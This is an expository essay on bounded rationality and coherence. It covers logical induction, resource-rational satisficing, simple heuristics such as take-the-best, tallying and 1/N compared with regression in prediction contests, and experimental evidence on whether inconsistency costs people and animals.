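*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) requires that no efficient opponent can exploit the agent without limit, but it doesn't require the agent to be coherent at any particular time. It treats the agent's credences as prices in a market, where a share in a claim is worth $1 if the claim is true. An agent with a credence of 0.1 that a particular digit of π is a 7 will buy or sell shares in that claim at 10 cents. A slow process, such as a program that searches for proofs, publishes more theorems each day.

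The opponents are traders, computer programs that place orders in response to prices. A trader is efficient if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than a fixed power of n. It exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. "Possible" covers every combination of true and false that the published theorems haven't yet ruled out. If the market always priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader could buy a share every day and gain 50 cents on each once the proof appeared. Traders can also profit from incoherent prices. If "A or B" is a theorem and shares in A and B cost 20 and 30 cents, a trader can pay 50 cents for one of each, and together they are worth at least a dollar.

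Garrabrant and colleagues construct a market that no efficient trader can exploit. Each day, their algorithm does the following:

1. It takes the next trader from a list of all efficient traders and adds it to those it already has. To make the list, it pairs every possible program with every possible time limit.
2. It gives the traders fixed budgets and scales down any order that could take one over its budget.
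3. It merges them into a single trader, with smaller and smaller weights for those further down the list, so that their combined losses are limited.
4. It searches for prices at which the merged trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, whatever turns out to be true.

Such prices always exist because traders must respond smoothly to prices. If a trader buys below 70 cents and sells above, its orders must shrink to zero as the price approaches 70 cents, so the market can set the price there. When there are many claims, and orders for one depend on the prices of others, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist.

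Over all time, the merged trader can gain at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or one dollar, so it cannot exploit the market. No trader on the list can either. If one could, the merged trader could too, because it includes a scaled-down copy of that trader and the others can lose only a limited amount.

This one requirement forces every price to settle eventually, because otherwise a trader could buy low and sell high for ever. It also makes the prices coherent in the limit and leads the market to learn patterns long before it can prove the claims involved. If no efficient program can predict distant digits of π, the market comes to give a credence of about 10% to each claim that such a digit is a 7. Once it has learned that certain claims exclude each other, their prices add up to at most about $1, even if nobody has yet worked out which is true.

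But these are long-run guarantees. On any given day, the prices may be badly incoherent, and a trader may make a large profit, though it can't keep doing so indefinitely. No algorithm can calculate in general how long a provable claim will take to reach a price near $1, because we could use it to decide which claims are provable, which is impossible. Garrabrant and colleagues call their method "ultimately impractical" and note that it doesn't select which claims to reason about. Still, it shows that an agent can be incoherent at every moment and yet limit how much any efficient opponent can win from it. It also partly supports the agent-foundations view, because resisting all such opponents pushes the agent's beliefs towards coherence.

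### The price of thinking

An agent that has to act must also decide when to stop thinking. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths call an agent resource-rational if it uses the procedure with the best expected result after subtracting the cost of thinking. In symbols, it chooses the procedure h that maximises

E[utility of the result of h] − E[cost of running h].

Suppose a travel assistant has to pick one of 20 hotels. Each hotel's value to the traveller is equally likely to be anywhere from £0 to £100, and researching a hotel costs £2.

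| Procedure | Expected value of hotel | Expected cost of research | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one without research | £50 | £0 | £50 |
| Take the first worth at least £80 | £90 | £10 | £80 |
| Research all 20 and take the best | £95 | £40 | £55 |

The satisficing rule does better here although it often misses the best hotel. If research cost only 10p per hotel, checking all 20 would be better, with a net value of £93 against £89. The rule's advantage in this example comes entirely from the cost of research. Simple rules can also have a statistical advantage, which doesn't depend on saving computation.

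The satisficing assistant is also inconsistent. If one hotel is worth £85 and another £90, it takes whichever it sees first, so reordering the list can change its choice. It could avoid this at almost no cost by always searching in alphabetical order, but its choices would be no better on average. To find the best hotel every time, it would have to spend about £30 more on research for a hotel worth only about £5 more.

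Resource rationality has a problem too, because deciding how much effort to make also takes effort. The assistant needs to know how much hotels vary before it can choose a good aspiration. It also has to decide whether finding the best one justifies the effort, and so on. A designer can do the calculation once for thousands of bookings, but that doesn't help with a new kind of task. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) describes a goal for further research, a complete decision theory that accounts for the resources used in computation.

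### Accuracy against coherence

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* that limited agents often have to give up some coherence to make more accurate judgements and better decisions. One of his examples is a buyer choosing between cars:

| Car | Price | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | $19,000 | 4 stars |
| B | $18,600 | 2.5 stars |
| C | $17,800 | 1 star |

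A very simple rule for choosing between two cars is to buy the cheaper one and consider safety only if the prices are equal. A more sensible rule ignores price differences under $1,000 and chooses the safer car in those cases. Suppose car A is safer than B, B is safer than C, and the price gap in each pair is under $1,000. The second rule then favours A over B and B over C. But if A costs $1,200 more than C, it also favours C over A, so its preferences form a circle, which cannot happen with the simpler rule.

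Thorstad relies on the common view that the second rule leads to better decisions. It does here if each star is worth $600 to the buyer, which makes A the best car for her and C the worst. The simple rule then gets all three comparisons wrong, while the circular one gets only the last wrong. But if she adds $600 per star and subtracts the price, she gets all three right and is also coherent, and with two features this takes almost no effort. The trade-off therefore arises only if she can't weigh everything, which is more likely when cars differ in fifty features and she has never worked out what each is worth to her. Thorstad acknowledges that considering all the information would remove the circle, but says that limited agents often can't do so.

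Using several procedures can also cause inconsistency. Thorstad describes a shopper who compares two cereals carefully, buys the better one, muesli, out of habit, and reconsiders from time to time. Meanwhile, the muesli's makers shrink the box and raise the price. When she reconsiders, she switches to granola, although neither cereal has changed since she bought muesli the week before. If she had used one quick rule every week, such as choosing the higher-quality cereal, she would have consistently bought muesli, even after it became the worse choice.

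This is compatible with De Bona and Staffel's theorem that moving towards coherence improves accuracy. They compare a set of credences with a corrected version of the same set, while Thorstad compares procedures that produce different judgements. An agent may lack the resources to run any procedure that would produce the corrected version.

The trade-off also applies to judgements of fact. Suppose someone compares the sizes of two cities by going through a list of clues, such as whether each has an airport, until one city is two clues ahead. Thorstad shows that with three cities, this method can rank A above B and B above C, but C above A. If no two cities are the same size, a circular ranking like this contains either one mistake or two. A consistent ranking may contain none, but it may also get all three comparisons wrong. A method that sometimes produces circular rankings can therefore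 be more accurate on average than one that never does. Thorstad gives reasons to expect this of his method, but he doesn't measure its accuracy.

Thorstad concludes in *Accuracy and Coherence* that the incoherence psychologists observe may come from fully rational processes. He is right, but a rational process can produce judgements that are not rational to keep. A doctor may be right to use a cheap screening test that sometimes gives false alarms, but she shouldn't keep believing an alarm after a better test shows it was false. Similarly, someone who notices that her judgements about the relative sizes of three cities form a circle knows that at least one of them is wrong. If she is about to rely on them, she should look up the populations, and if nothing depends on them, she can reasonably leave them as they are.

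## How simple heuristics perform in analysis and in prediction contests

Researchers test claims like Thorstad's about which methods are more accurate by using rival methods to predict the same new cases and counting the correct answers. They have also worked out mathematically when a rule that ignores most of the evidence should do as well as one that weighs all of it.

### Take-the-best and tallying

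Most of the contests involve two heuristics for judging which of two options ranks higher on something not yet known, such as which of two houses will sell for more. Both use cues, which in this example are features that tend to go with a higher price. A cue's validity is the proportion of past pairs in which the option with the cue ranked higher, counting only pairs where one option had the cue and the other didn't. If one of the two houses had a garden in each of ten such pairs, and the house with the garden sold for more in eight of them, the validity of a garden is 0.8.

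Gigerenzer and Goldstein introduced take-the-best in 1996. It has three steps:

1. Check the cue with the highest validity.
2. If only one option has it, choose that option and ignore all the other cues.
3. If both options have it or neither does, go on to the next most valid cue. If no cues are left, guess.

Tallying does without the order and the validities:

1. Count the cues that each option has.
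2. Choose the option with more of them, or guess if the numbers are equal.

| Cue | Validity | House A | House B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good school nearby | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| Garden | 0.8 | yes | no |
| Garage | 0.7 | no | yes |
| New kitchen | 0.6 | no | yes |

Both houses are near a school, so take-the-best moves on to the garden. That cue favors house A, so take-the-best selects A without checking the garage or the kitchen. Tallying counts two cues for A and three for B, so it selects B.

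### When one reason is enough

Which answer is right depends on what the features are worth. Suppose a good school adds £80,000 to the price, a garden £40,000, a garage £20,000 and a new kitchen £10,000. A's garden is worth more than B's garage and kitchen together, so take-the-best is right. With these values it is always right, because each feature is worth more than all the less valuable ones combined. Psychologists call such weights noncompensatory. If a garage were worth £30,000 and a new kitchen £20,000, B would sell for £10,000 more and tallying would be right.

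Gigerenzer notes that critics have called rules like take-the-best irrational because no utility function can represent them. That can be true when the cues are continuous quantities, such as floor area. With four yes-or-no cues, however, weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 define a utility function, and take-the-best always picks the house with the higher total. Tallying also gives each house a single score, so neither rule can produce circular preferences here. Tallying can produce them if it asks only which house is better on each of several numerical cues. If three houses score (3, 1, 2), (2, 3, 1) and (1, 2, 3) for size, light and quiet, the first beats the second on two of the three cues, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. But a contest with yes-or-no cues mainly tests how much information a good decision needs, and provides little evidence about whether the decision maker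 has to be coherent.

Simple rules also do well when one option dominates the other, with at least one cue in its favour and none against it. Tallying, take-the-best with any cue order, and any weighted sum with positive weights all favour the dominant option.

A weaker condition, cumulative dominance, requires only that we know which cues matter more. Şimşek, in *Linear decision rule as aspiration for simple decision heuristics* (2013), illustrates it with two piles of coins. One has six dollar coins, four fifty-cent coins and two ten-cent coins, and the other has three, five and one. Neither pile dominates, because the second has more fifty-cent coins. But if we add up the coins from the most valuable kind downwards, the running totals are 6, 10 and 12 for the first pile and 3, 8 and 9 for the second. The first pile is ahead at every stage, so it must be worth more. We can see why by writing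 the value of a pile as

0.50 × (dollar coins) + 0.40 × (dollar and fifty-cent coins) + 0.10 × (all coins).

Each multiplier is the gap between one coin's value and the next, so all three are positive as long as the order is right. The piles are worth $8.20 and $5.60. Someone who compared only the dollar coins, or just counted the coins, would have chosen correctly.

Şimşek measured how common these conditions are in 51 data sets from fields such as biology, economics, medicine and sport. Each set yielded pairs of objects to compare, and a regression, which fits a weight to each cue from past cases, supplied a weighted sum. In half of the sets the cues were at least this favourable:

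| Share of pairs (median across data sets) | Original cues | Cues reduced to high or low |
|---|---|---|
| One option dominates, or the two are equivalent | 16% | 54% |
| The same for cumulative dominance | 62% | 89% |
| The first cue that differs gives the same answer as the full sum | 85% | 96% |

Noncompensatory weights were rare. In 32 of the 51 sets, fewer than 1% of the fitted formulas had them. One cue usually gave the same answer anyway, because the remaining cues seldom all point the other way. There are two reasons for caution. Reducing the cues to high or low helps simple rules, but it also lowered the average accuracy of the full sum from 79% to 74%. And the one-cue rule took its cue order from the regression, so the study shows that good simple rules exist in these environments, but a decision maker would still have to find them.

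### Why ignoring information can reduce errors

These conditions explain how a simple rule can tie with the best weighted sum. To explain how it can win, we need to consider where the weights come from. A forecaster has to estimate them from a limited number of past cases, and the estimates will reflect the accidents of those cases as well as any lasting pattern. Statisticians divide the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

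expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the gap between the truth and a method's average prediction across all the samples it might have learned from. Variance is how much the method's predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method can predict.

Suppose a baker wants to predict tomorrow's demand for bread. Average demand is 52.2 loaves, with a day-to-day variance of 120. Her rule is to always predict 50 loaves. This is 2.2 loaves below the average, so its squared bias is about 5, but it has no variance because it ignores her sales. Her assistant predicts the average of the last n days, which has no bias but a variance of 120/n.

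| Days of sales data | Fixed rule: bias² + variance | Average of past sales: bias² + variance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 20 |
| 12 | 5 | 10 |
| 24 | 5 | 5 |
| 60 | 5 | 2 |

The fixed rule is more accurate than the average until the assistant has 24 days of data, and less accurate after that. The noise of 120 affects both equally, so neither will look very accurate on any single day.

The baker's rule would be more accurate in the first three weeks even if calculating averages took no effort, whereas the satisficing rule in the hotel example did better only because research cost money. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, argue against the usual view that heuristics always give up accuracy to save effort.

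Take-the-best learns the validities of its cues, but it has little else to learn because it doesn't estimate exact weights and ignores how the cues overlap. Şimşek and Buckmann, in *Learning From Small Samples*, calculate how quickly someone can learn the direction of a cue. Suppose larger houses sell for more in 80% of pairs, but a newcomer doesn't know this. If she copies the result of a single past pair, she will have the direction right with probability 0.8. Her next decision will then be right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After three pairs, this probability is 0.74, close to the maximum of 0.8.

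### Contests on real data

The best-known contest is by Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein, who published it in 1999. They used 20 data sets, with questions such as which of two houses costs more, which of two mammals sleeps longer and which of two schools has more dropouts. Each method learned from part of a data set and then answered questions about the rest. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) give the average results:

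| Method | Cues used | Correct on cases it had learned from | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| One reason, cues in random order | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fitted the old cases best but lost nine points on new ones, as we would expect of a method with high variance. Take-the-best lost four points, but its lead over regression is modest and depends on the set-up. The cues were recorded only as high or low, which discards detail that regression could have used. Behavioral Scientist's *Simple Heuristics That Make Algorithms Smart* reports that, depending on the specification, take-the-best either won or did about as well as regression.

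Şimşek and Buckmann ran a larger contest with 63 data sets and kept the numerical detail. When the methods learned from half of the objects, logistic regression was right 74.7% of the time, a standard decision-tree algorithm 74.6%, take-the-best 74.3%, a rule that always used the same single cue 73.4%, and tallying 72.5%. When the methods had only a handful of training pairs, tallying was generally the most accurate.

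The gap was slightly larger when heuristics were compared with stronger methods. *Decision Heuristics for Comparison* (2017) compared them with support vector machines and random forests, two powerful machine-learning methods, on 56 data sets. On average the heuristics were a few percentage points behind the best method, though on many data sets they did best for at least some amounts of training data. A difference of a few points could matter a great deal to a hospital that makes thousands of diagnoses, though it matters little to someone choosing a house.

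Forecasting contests show a similar change. *Why we need biased AI* (2022) cites the M4 competition, which compared 61 methods on 100,000 time series. Simple methods did better than complex ones, and combinations of the two looked most promising. In its successor, the M5, entrants forecast Walmart's sales, and machine-learning methods took the top places. The winning team still used a simple rule, giving all its models equal weight when it averaged their forecasts.

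### Dividing money equally

Investors face the same problem of estimating weights. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for a theory that says an investor should work out the best mix of assets from their average returns and how they rise and fall together. The 1/N heuristic is to divide the money equally among the N assets. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 1/N with 14 optimising models on seven data sets and found that none was consistently better. They calculated that Markowitz's method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat 1/N with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50.

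In his popular retelling, Gigerenzer used the second figure to say that investors should stay with the simple rule for about five hundred years. Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, finds the academic evidence messier. No model won consistently, but that does not mean 1/N beat them all.

Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the test with data up to 2023. Again no strategy beat 1/N on every data set and measure, but more of them beat it in some cases than in the original study. They also compared Sharpe ratios. This ratio is the average return above a safe investment divided by its variability, and the results depended heavily on the assets. With weights estimated from the previous ten years, Markowitz's method scored 0.06 on a set of industry portfolios, against 0.22 for 1/N. It would have scored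 0.55 if its weights could have been based on the whole record in advance. On a set that sorted companies by size and value, it scored 0.42 against 0.19 for 1/N. The strategy that beat 1/N most often on this measure was also simple. It gives each asset an equal share of the risk instead of the money.

*When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) shows that equal portfolio weights are optimal when assets move together in a particular way, and finds that many real markets come close to meeting this condition. For short horizons, it recommends moving estimated weights closer to equal. Over longer horizons, lasting patterns in the data make optimised weights more competitive.

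### Heuristics as strong assumptions

If partly equal weights often do better than either extreme, the advantage of heuristics may not come from ignoring information. Parpart, Jones and Love make this case mathematically in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018). A prior is what a Bayesian believes before seeing the data. The paper's first family of models starts with a prior that the cues have known directions and similar weights. If the prior is very weak, the data determine the weights and the result is a form of regression. As the prior gets stronger, the weights become more equal, until in the limit the data no longer affect them and the model becomes tallying. A second family works the same way, except that the prior concerns overlap between cues, and its limit can be either take-the-best or tallying.

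When Parpart and colleagues ran these models on the 20 data sets from the 1999 contest, a prior of intermediate strength gave the best predictions in every set. They concluded that throwing information away is rarely the best policy, and that heuristics succeed because their built-in assumptions roughly fit the world. They also found that take-the-best predicted house prices better than regression after 20 training pairs but worse after 100, much as the baker's fixed rule lost its lead. When they fixed the direction of every cue in advance, regression beat tallying. Much of regression's trouble with small samples seems to be that it sometimes gets the direction of a cue wrong, for example by estimating that a garden lowers the price.

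This is a strong objection to the idea that less information is better in itself. It is weaker as practical advice, because the best strength differed between data sets and someone facing a new problem doesn't know it. Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2020), in *Robust priors for regularized regression*, offer a partial answer. Ordinary regularised regression pulls all the weights towards zero, so it predicts badly if the pull is too strong. Their methods instead pull the weights towards those of tallying or take-the-best. With 50 training pairs, these methods did well on the 20 data sets at every strength, because at worst they turned into a reasonable heuristic. The target had to be sensible, since the advantage disappeared when the target was a shuffled set of weights from an ordinary regression.

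### Consistent formulas and inconsistent experts

Comparisons with human experts, rather than between formulas, show that simple rules also benefit from treating identical cases identically. In *Man versus model of man* (1970), the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had judged from personality-test scores whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted a weighted sum that predicted the clinician's own judgements, without using the true diagnoses. When he replaced the clinicians with their formulas, the average correlation with the diagnoses rose from 0.28 to 0.31, where 1 would be perfect.

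A formula that copies a clinician's judgements can predict better than the clinician because it always applies the clinician's usual weights, while the clinician may weigh the same scores differently from one day to the next. The formula also leaves out any good judgement about exceptional patients, so its better predictions imply that the inconsistency hurt accuracy more than that judgement helped.

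Robyn Dawes went further in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979). An improper linear model is a weighted sum whose weights aren't fitted to the outcome. In one of his examples, a committee chose graduate students, and teachers rated those students some years later.

| Basis of prediction | Correlation with later ratings |
|---|---|
| The committee's own judgements | 0.19 |
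| A formula that copies the committee | 0.25 |
| Random weights with the right signs, on average | 0.39 |
| Equal weights | 0.48 |

Only the rise from 0.19 to 0.25 is a clear benefit of consistency, because the formula behind it uses the committee's own weights. The later gains come from replacing poor weights with better ones.

Martin Yu and Nathan Kuncel compared randomly weighted formulas with expert judgment in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (2020). Consultants had rated 847 candidates for executive jobs on seven qualities and then given each candidate an overall score. Yu and Kuncel generated 10,000 sets of random weights for the seven ratings and checked whether each set predicted job performance better than the consultants' overall scores. In two of their three samples, every set did, and in the third, 77% did.

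*Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) reports a similar result for decisions about whether to release defendants before trial. A short checklist based on a defendant's age and record of missed court dates did better than the judges and about as well as a random forest that used all the available information.

These findings complicate the choice between consistency and rules of thumb, because here the rule of thumb is the consistent option. Even a formula with random weights ranks all candidates in a single order, so it never prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. But the formulas worked only because someone had picked relevant cues and knew whether each one counted for or against a candidate. A formula that preferred candidates with low ratings would have been just as consistent, but its predictions would have been reliably wrong.

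### A decision tree for chest pain

Doctors at a Michigan hospital had been sending about 90% of patients with severe chest pain to the coronary care unit, including many who didn't need it. Lee Green and David Mehr designed a tree with three questions for them:

1. Does the electrocardiogram show a change in a segment known as ST? If so, send the patient to the coronary care unit.
2. If not, is chest pain the main complaint? If it isn't, assign a regular bed.
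3. If it is, does the patient have any of a few other warning signs, such as an earlier heart attack? If so, send the patient to the coronary care unit, and otherwise assign a regular bed.

Gigerenzer reports that the tree predicted heart disease faster and more accurately than a standard logistic regression. A doctor can remember it, explain it, and see which answer led to a decision. The order of the exits also determines which mistakes the tree makes. If a "yes" to any question led straight to the coronary care unit, the tree would miss fewer heart attacks but send more healthy people there. So the tree is simple, but its designer still had to weigh one kind of error against the other in advance.

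### Gigerenzer's case against axiomatic rationality

Gigerenzer thinks this research supports his view that the axioms of decision theory have authority only in small worlds, and that elsewhere we should judge a rule by how well it suits the environment. He also concludes from it that people should use take-the-best instead of a weighted sum when the weights are noncompensatory or when one option dominates another, even if only cumulatively.

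One of Gigerenzer's examples is a retailer that wants to know which customers will buy again. Experienced managers use the hiatus heuristic, which predicts that anyone who hasn't bought anything for nine months won't buy again. Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim found that it was more accurate than a statistical model that uses more information to estimate each customer's probability of returning. Gigerenzer calls this a less-is-more effect, meaning that a method makes better predictions than another while using only part of the other's information.

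In *Cognitive Success* (2019), the philosopher Gerhard Schurz and the psychologist Ralph Hertwig defend a similar standard. They reject justifying rules by intuition, because opposite rules can each fit somebody's intuitions. They propose judging a method by how well it works where it applies and by how many situations it applies to. The second test is hard for heuristics to pass. The hiatus rule may work very well for an airline's customers, but it can't help the airline decide which aircraft to buy.

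The evidence also supports the large-world argument less than it seems to. In the contests, the researchers had already listed the options and cues, and the new cases came from the same data set as the old ones. Gigerenzer himself says the error formula covers a minimal kind of uncertainty, with a stable population and random samples. A Bayesian can also work under these conditions, and Parpart and colleagues found that a Bayesian with a suitable prior did better than the heuristics. The contests therefore support simple rules when data are scarce, but they don't test what happens when nobody has foreseen an event, which is where Gigerenzer says heuristics matter most.

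### Choosing a heuristic when the world changes

A decision maker also has to know which heuristic to use. Take-the-best and tallying disagreed about the two houses, and we had to know what each feature was worth to see which was right. But someone who knew that could just add up the values. Critics have made the related complaint that the order of the cues is hard to learn. By one estimate, it would take 30,627 comparisons to establish the order for judging the size of German cities.

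Şimşek and Buckmann reply that a few independent comparisons are usually enough. An agent can also try several rules on past cases and keep the best, or start with tallying and switch to weights as data accumulate. All of this requires feedback, which a shopkeeper gets every day but someone deciding whether to emigrate may get only once. Choosing rules by their results also requires the agent to estimate how well each rule will do in the case at hand, which brings back some of what the heuristics were meant to avoid.

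Past success is a poor guide once conditions change. Suppose a rival shop closes and the baker's average demand rises from 52.2 loaves to 80. She could use her fixed rule, use her assistant's 24-day average, or expect to sell what she sold yesterday.

| Rule | Expected squared error in normal times | Expected squared error on the second day after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Always expect 50 | 125 | 1,020 |
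| Average of the last 24 days | 125 | 835 |
| Same as yesterday | 240 | 240 |

The fixed rule never recovers, while the average takes more than three weeks to catch up. Using yesterday's sales as the forecast works poorly in normal times but adjusts after one day, so it can do well when conditions keep shifting. *Why we need biased AI* reports that a rule based on the most recent figure could outperform a model with 45 variables that Google built from 50 million search queries. Simplicity alone doesn't make a rule robust, since the best and worst rules for the baker's second day are both simpler than the average.

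An opponent who knows which heuristic someone uses can exploit it. If buyers judge houses by take-the-best and compare lawns first, a seller can lay a cheap lawn and let the roof rot. Todd and Gigerenzer describe a short trial in which investing in companies that people recognised matched or beat professional stock pickers, but a company can buy recognition with advertising.

The 1/N rule can also be exploited, because it depends on how somebody has divided up the options. An investor who follows it puts half her money in shares if she is offered one share fund and one bond fund. If the provider splits the share fund into two identical ones, she puts two-thirds in shares, even though the investments available to her are the same. A provider that earns higher fees on shares therefore has an incentive to split the fund again.

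## What inconsistency costs people and animals

Investors who follow the 1/N rule can be exploited, but researchers have to observe people and animals to find out how often inconsistency harms them.

### The search for victims

Arkes and colleagues searched the scientific literature for anyone who had been repeatedly exploited because of circular preferences. They found 107 articles on the subject but no such person. They also looked for evidence that other kinds of inconsistency are costly. Hundreds of studies show that people choose differently when researchers describe the same outcomes as losses instead of gains. Only a few, on negotiation, came close to measuring a cost, and in those a focus on losses sometimes raised the two sides' combined profits. Another 200 publications concerned cases where adding a third option changes the choice between the first two, and none demonstrated a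 cost.

Arkes and colleagues also asked roughly 1,000 researchers for examples of incoherence making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. Those who replied named ten studies, only one of which seemed relevant. Its participants placed bets that broke the conjunction rule, under which two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is on its own. For example, someone breaks the rule by betting more money on "rain and a late train" than on "a late train". The bets were hypothetical, but the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had found much the same with real payoffs. A person who bets like this wins less often than she could, even if nobody tries to trick her.

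Arkes and colleagues don't treat this as proof that incoherence is harmless. They suggest that the evidence may be thin because researchers thought the harm too obvious to test, or because they looked for it, found nothing and couldn't publish. The search for money pumps was also narrow. It would have found a person whom traders had cheated repeatedly, but not the employer whose travel assistant lost £80 over two ordinary bookings.

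Inconsistency can harm other people. In one experiment, 27 legal professionals, including judges and law professors, read realistic files on rape cases with DNA evidence. When the files gave the reliability of the DNA test as probabilities, 45% of them found the defendant guilty. When the files gave the same information as numbers of people, 32% did. Among law students, the figures were 55% and 33%. A judge who is inconsistent in this way could send a defendant to prison without being harmed by the inconsistency.

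### Preference reversals and arbitrage

The clearest evidence about what people do when inconsistency costs them money comes from experiments with pairs of bets. In a well-known pair, the safer bet has a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. The long shot has an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. The bets pay almost the same on average, $3.86 and $3.85. Many people would rather play the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. Psychologists call this a preference reversal, because the ranking changes depending on whether people choose between the bets or price them.

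Arkes and colleagues show how inconsistency could cost someone $2. A woman prefers ticket A, the safer bet, to ticket B, the long shot, but values A at $3 and B at $5. She starts with $2.

1. She buys B for $5, which leaves her $3 in debt.
2. She gladly swaps B for A, because she prefers A.
3. She sells A for $3, which pays off the debt.

She now has no ticket and no money. The example assumes that she would buy B for $5 because she wouldn't sell it for less. In practice, people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. If she would pay only $3 for B, the trader makes nothing.

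Of 1,036 articles on preference reversals, only four tested whether people who reversed their preferences then lost money. The researchers used arbitrage, trading with participants on the participants' own stated terms and taking money from those whose answers conflicted. In *Rationality spillovers* (Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, 2003), the reversal rate started at 33%, halved after three rounds and was below 5% after the ninth. In a 2007 experiment by Cherry and Shogren, all but 2 of 54 participants stopped making reversals after three rounds. In an earlier experiment by Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu, reversals in one group fell from 55 to 1 after three trades. In the fourth, from 1985, participants reversed their preferences as often as before, but each reversal cost them 39% less on average.

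People mostly became consistent by lowering the price they put on the long shot. Cherry and colleagues found that the lesson carried over to hypothetical lotteries with quite different prizes, such as seeing a grizzly bear. Participants in the 2007 experiment learned it even when the researchers only described money pumps to them.

People learn this lesson much less well in ordinary markets. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, ran repeated markets without arbitrage. The gap between buying and selling prices shrank with experience, but preference reversals did not become rarer. One reason may be that only some mistakes lose people money. Suppose a woman bids $6 in an auction for a ticket that is worth $4 to her, and everyone who wins pays the same market price. If that price is $5, she overpays and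 may learn from it. At $3 she gets a bargain, and at $7 she buys nothing, so neither price gives her a reason to change her bid.

Loomes and colleagues add that, outside the laboratory, people rarely encounter an open money pump except in a confidence trick. They probably protect themselves with a heuristic, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, rather than with consistent preferences.

These results partly support both sides of the debate. If incoherence rarely harms people, they have little reason to get rid of it, as Gigerenzer would expect. But when it quickly and visibly loses them money, most become more coherent within a few rounds, as the agent-foundations view predicts for agents under that kind of pressure. The experiments don't show how many people would make such trades voluntarily, because Chu and Chu, for example, forced their participants to make them.

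### Consistent beliefs and accurate ones

Inconsistency might also do harm indirectly, if people with inconsistent beliefs tend to have wrong ones. Arkes and colleagues knew of only one study that had checked this for a decision with serious consequences. In that study, Nathan Berg, Guido Biele and Gigerenzer asked 125 academics, nearly all economists, to estimate how common prostate cancer is, how often the PSA test detects it, how often the test gives a false alarm, and how likely a man who tests positive is to have the cancer.

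By Bayes' rule, the first three answers determine the fourth. Someone who thinks that 10% of men have the cancer, that the test detects 80% of cases and that it gives a false alarm for 20% of healthy men should conclude that a man who tests positive has a 31% chance of having the cancer. Those four answers are consistent, even if they are all wrong. Across the 125 academics, the correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

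This is good evidence that consistency is a poor guide to who knows the facts. It doesn't show that consistency and knowledge are unrelated in general, since anyone who got all four figures exactly right would have to be consistent.

In a study of more than 800 people by Berg, Catherine Eckel and Cathleen Johnson, participants whose choices violated expected utility theory and changed inconsistently over time earned more on average than the others. This held after the researchers adjusted for income, success at school and attitudes to risk. But expected utility theory doesn't require people to earn as much as possible, so lower earnings don't prove that the consistent participants did worse by their own standards.

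### The last apple

Some apparent inconsistencies serve a purpose. The economist Amartya Sen describes a dinner guest who receives a fruit basket with one apple. He would like the apple, but he politely takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, he would have taken one. The second apple reverses his preference between taking an apple and taking nothing. This violates a standard consistency condition, that an extra option should not change the ranking of the others.

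The violation disappears if we count taking the last apple and taking one of two apples as different outcomes. Gustafsson's rule allows this, because it is reasonable to care about leaving the other guests without fruit. But the condition then rules out much less. The guest's two decisions no longer share an apple-taking option, so his choice in one can't conflict with his choice in the other.

The finer description still makes predictions. If the guest refuses the last apple out of politeness, he should take it once everyone else has had one, or when the host brings in another basket. If he still refuses, we need a different explanation. Sen concluded that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's goals or values. Arkes and colleagues add that the guest may be following a consistent rule of taking the last item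 only after everyone else has had one.

### Hungry animals

*State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* similarly argues that an option's value to an animal depends on the animal's condition as well as on the option. If a bird feeds in a safe place when it is fat and in a richer but riskier place when it is thin, its goal has not changed. Its choices are consistent if we include its energy reserves in the description.

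That won't explain every case. In 2007 the biologists Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer modelled an animal that could starve or be eaten while looking for food in winter. Its reserves could range from 0 to 40 units. At levels from 15 to 38, its best choices between pairs of three feeding sites formed a circle, even though its reserves were the same in each comparison. This can happen if the animal will have to choose between the same two sites again, because its chance of survival at one site then depends on which other site is available. If each site offered a fixed chance of survival, the three could be ranked and the best choices couldn't form a circle.

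Suppose a bird must survive two days, with the same two sites available each day. It starts with two units of energy and uses one a day. Food provides two units, and the bird starves if it ends a day with no energy left.

| Site | Chance that a predator kills the bird | Chance of food |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 20% |
| B | 10% | 80% |
| C | 5% | 100% |

If the bird makes the best choice on the second day, its chances of surviving both days are as follows:

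| Sites available | Bird starts at the first site | Bird starts at the second site |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 78% | 85% |
| B and C | 86% | 90% |
| C and A | 95% | 96% |

The bird should therefore choose B over A, C over B, and A over C. When C is available, the bird can spend the first day in safety at A, because C is sure to provide food on the second. When the only other option is B, waiting is too dangerous.

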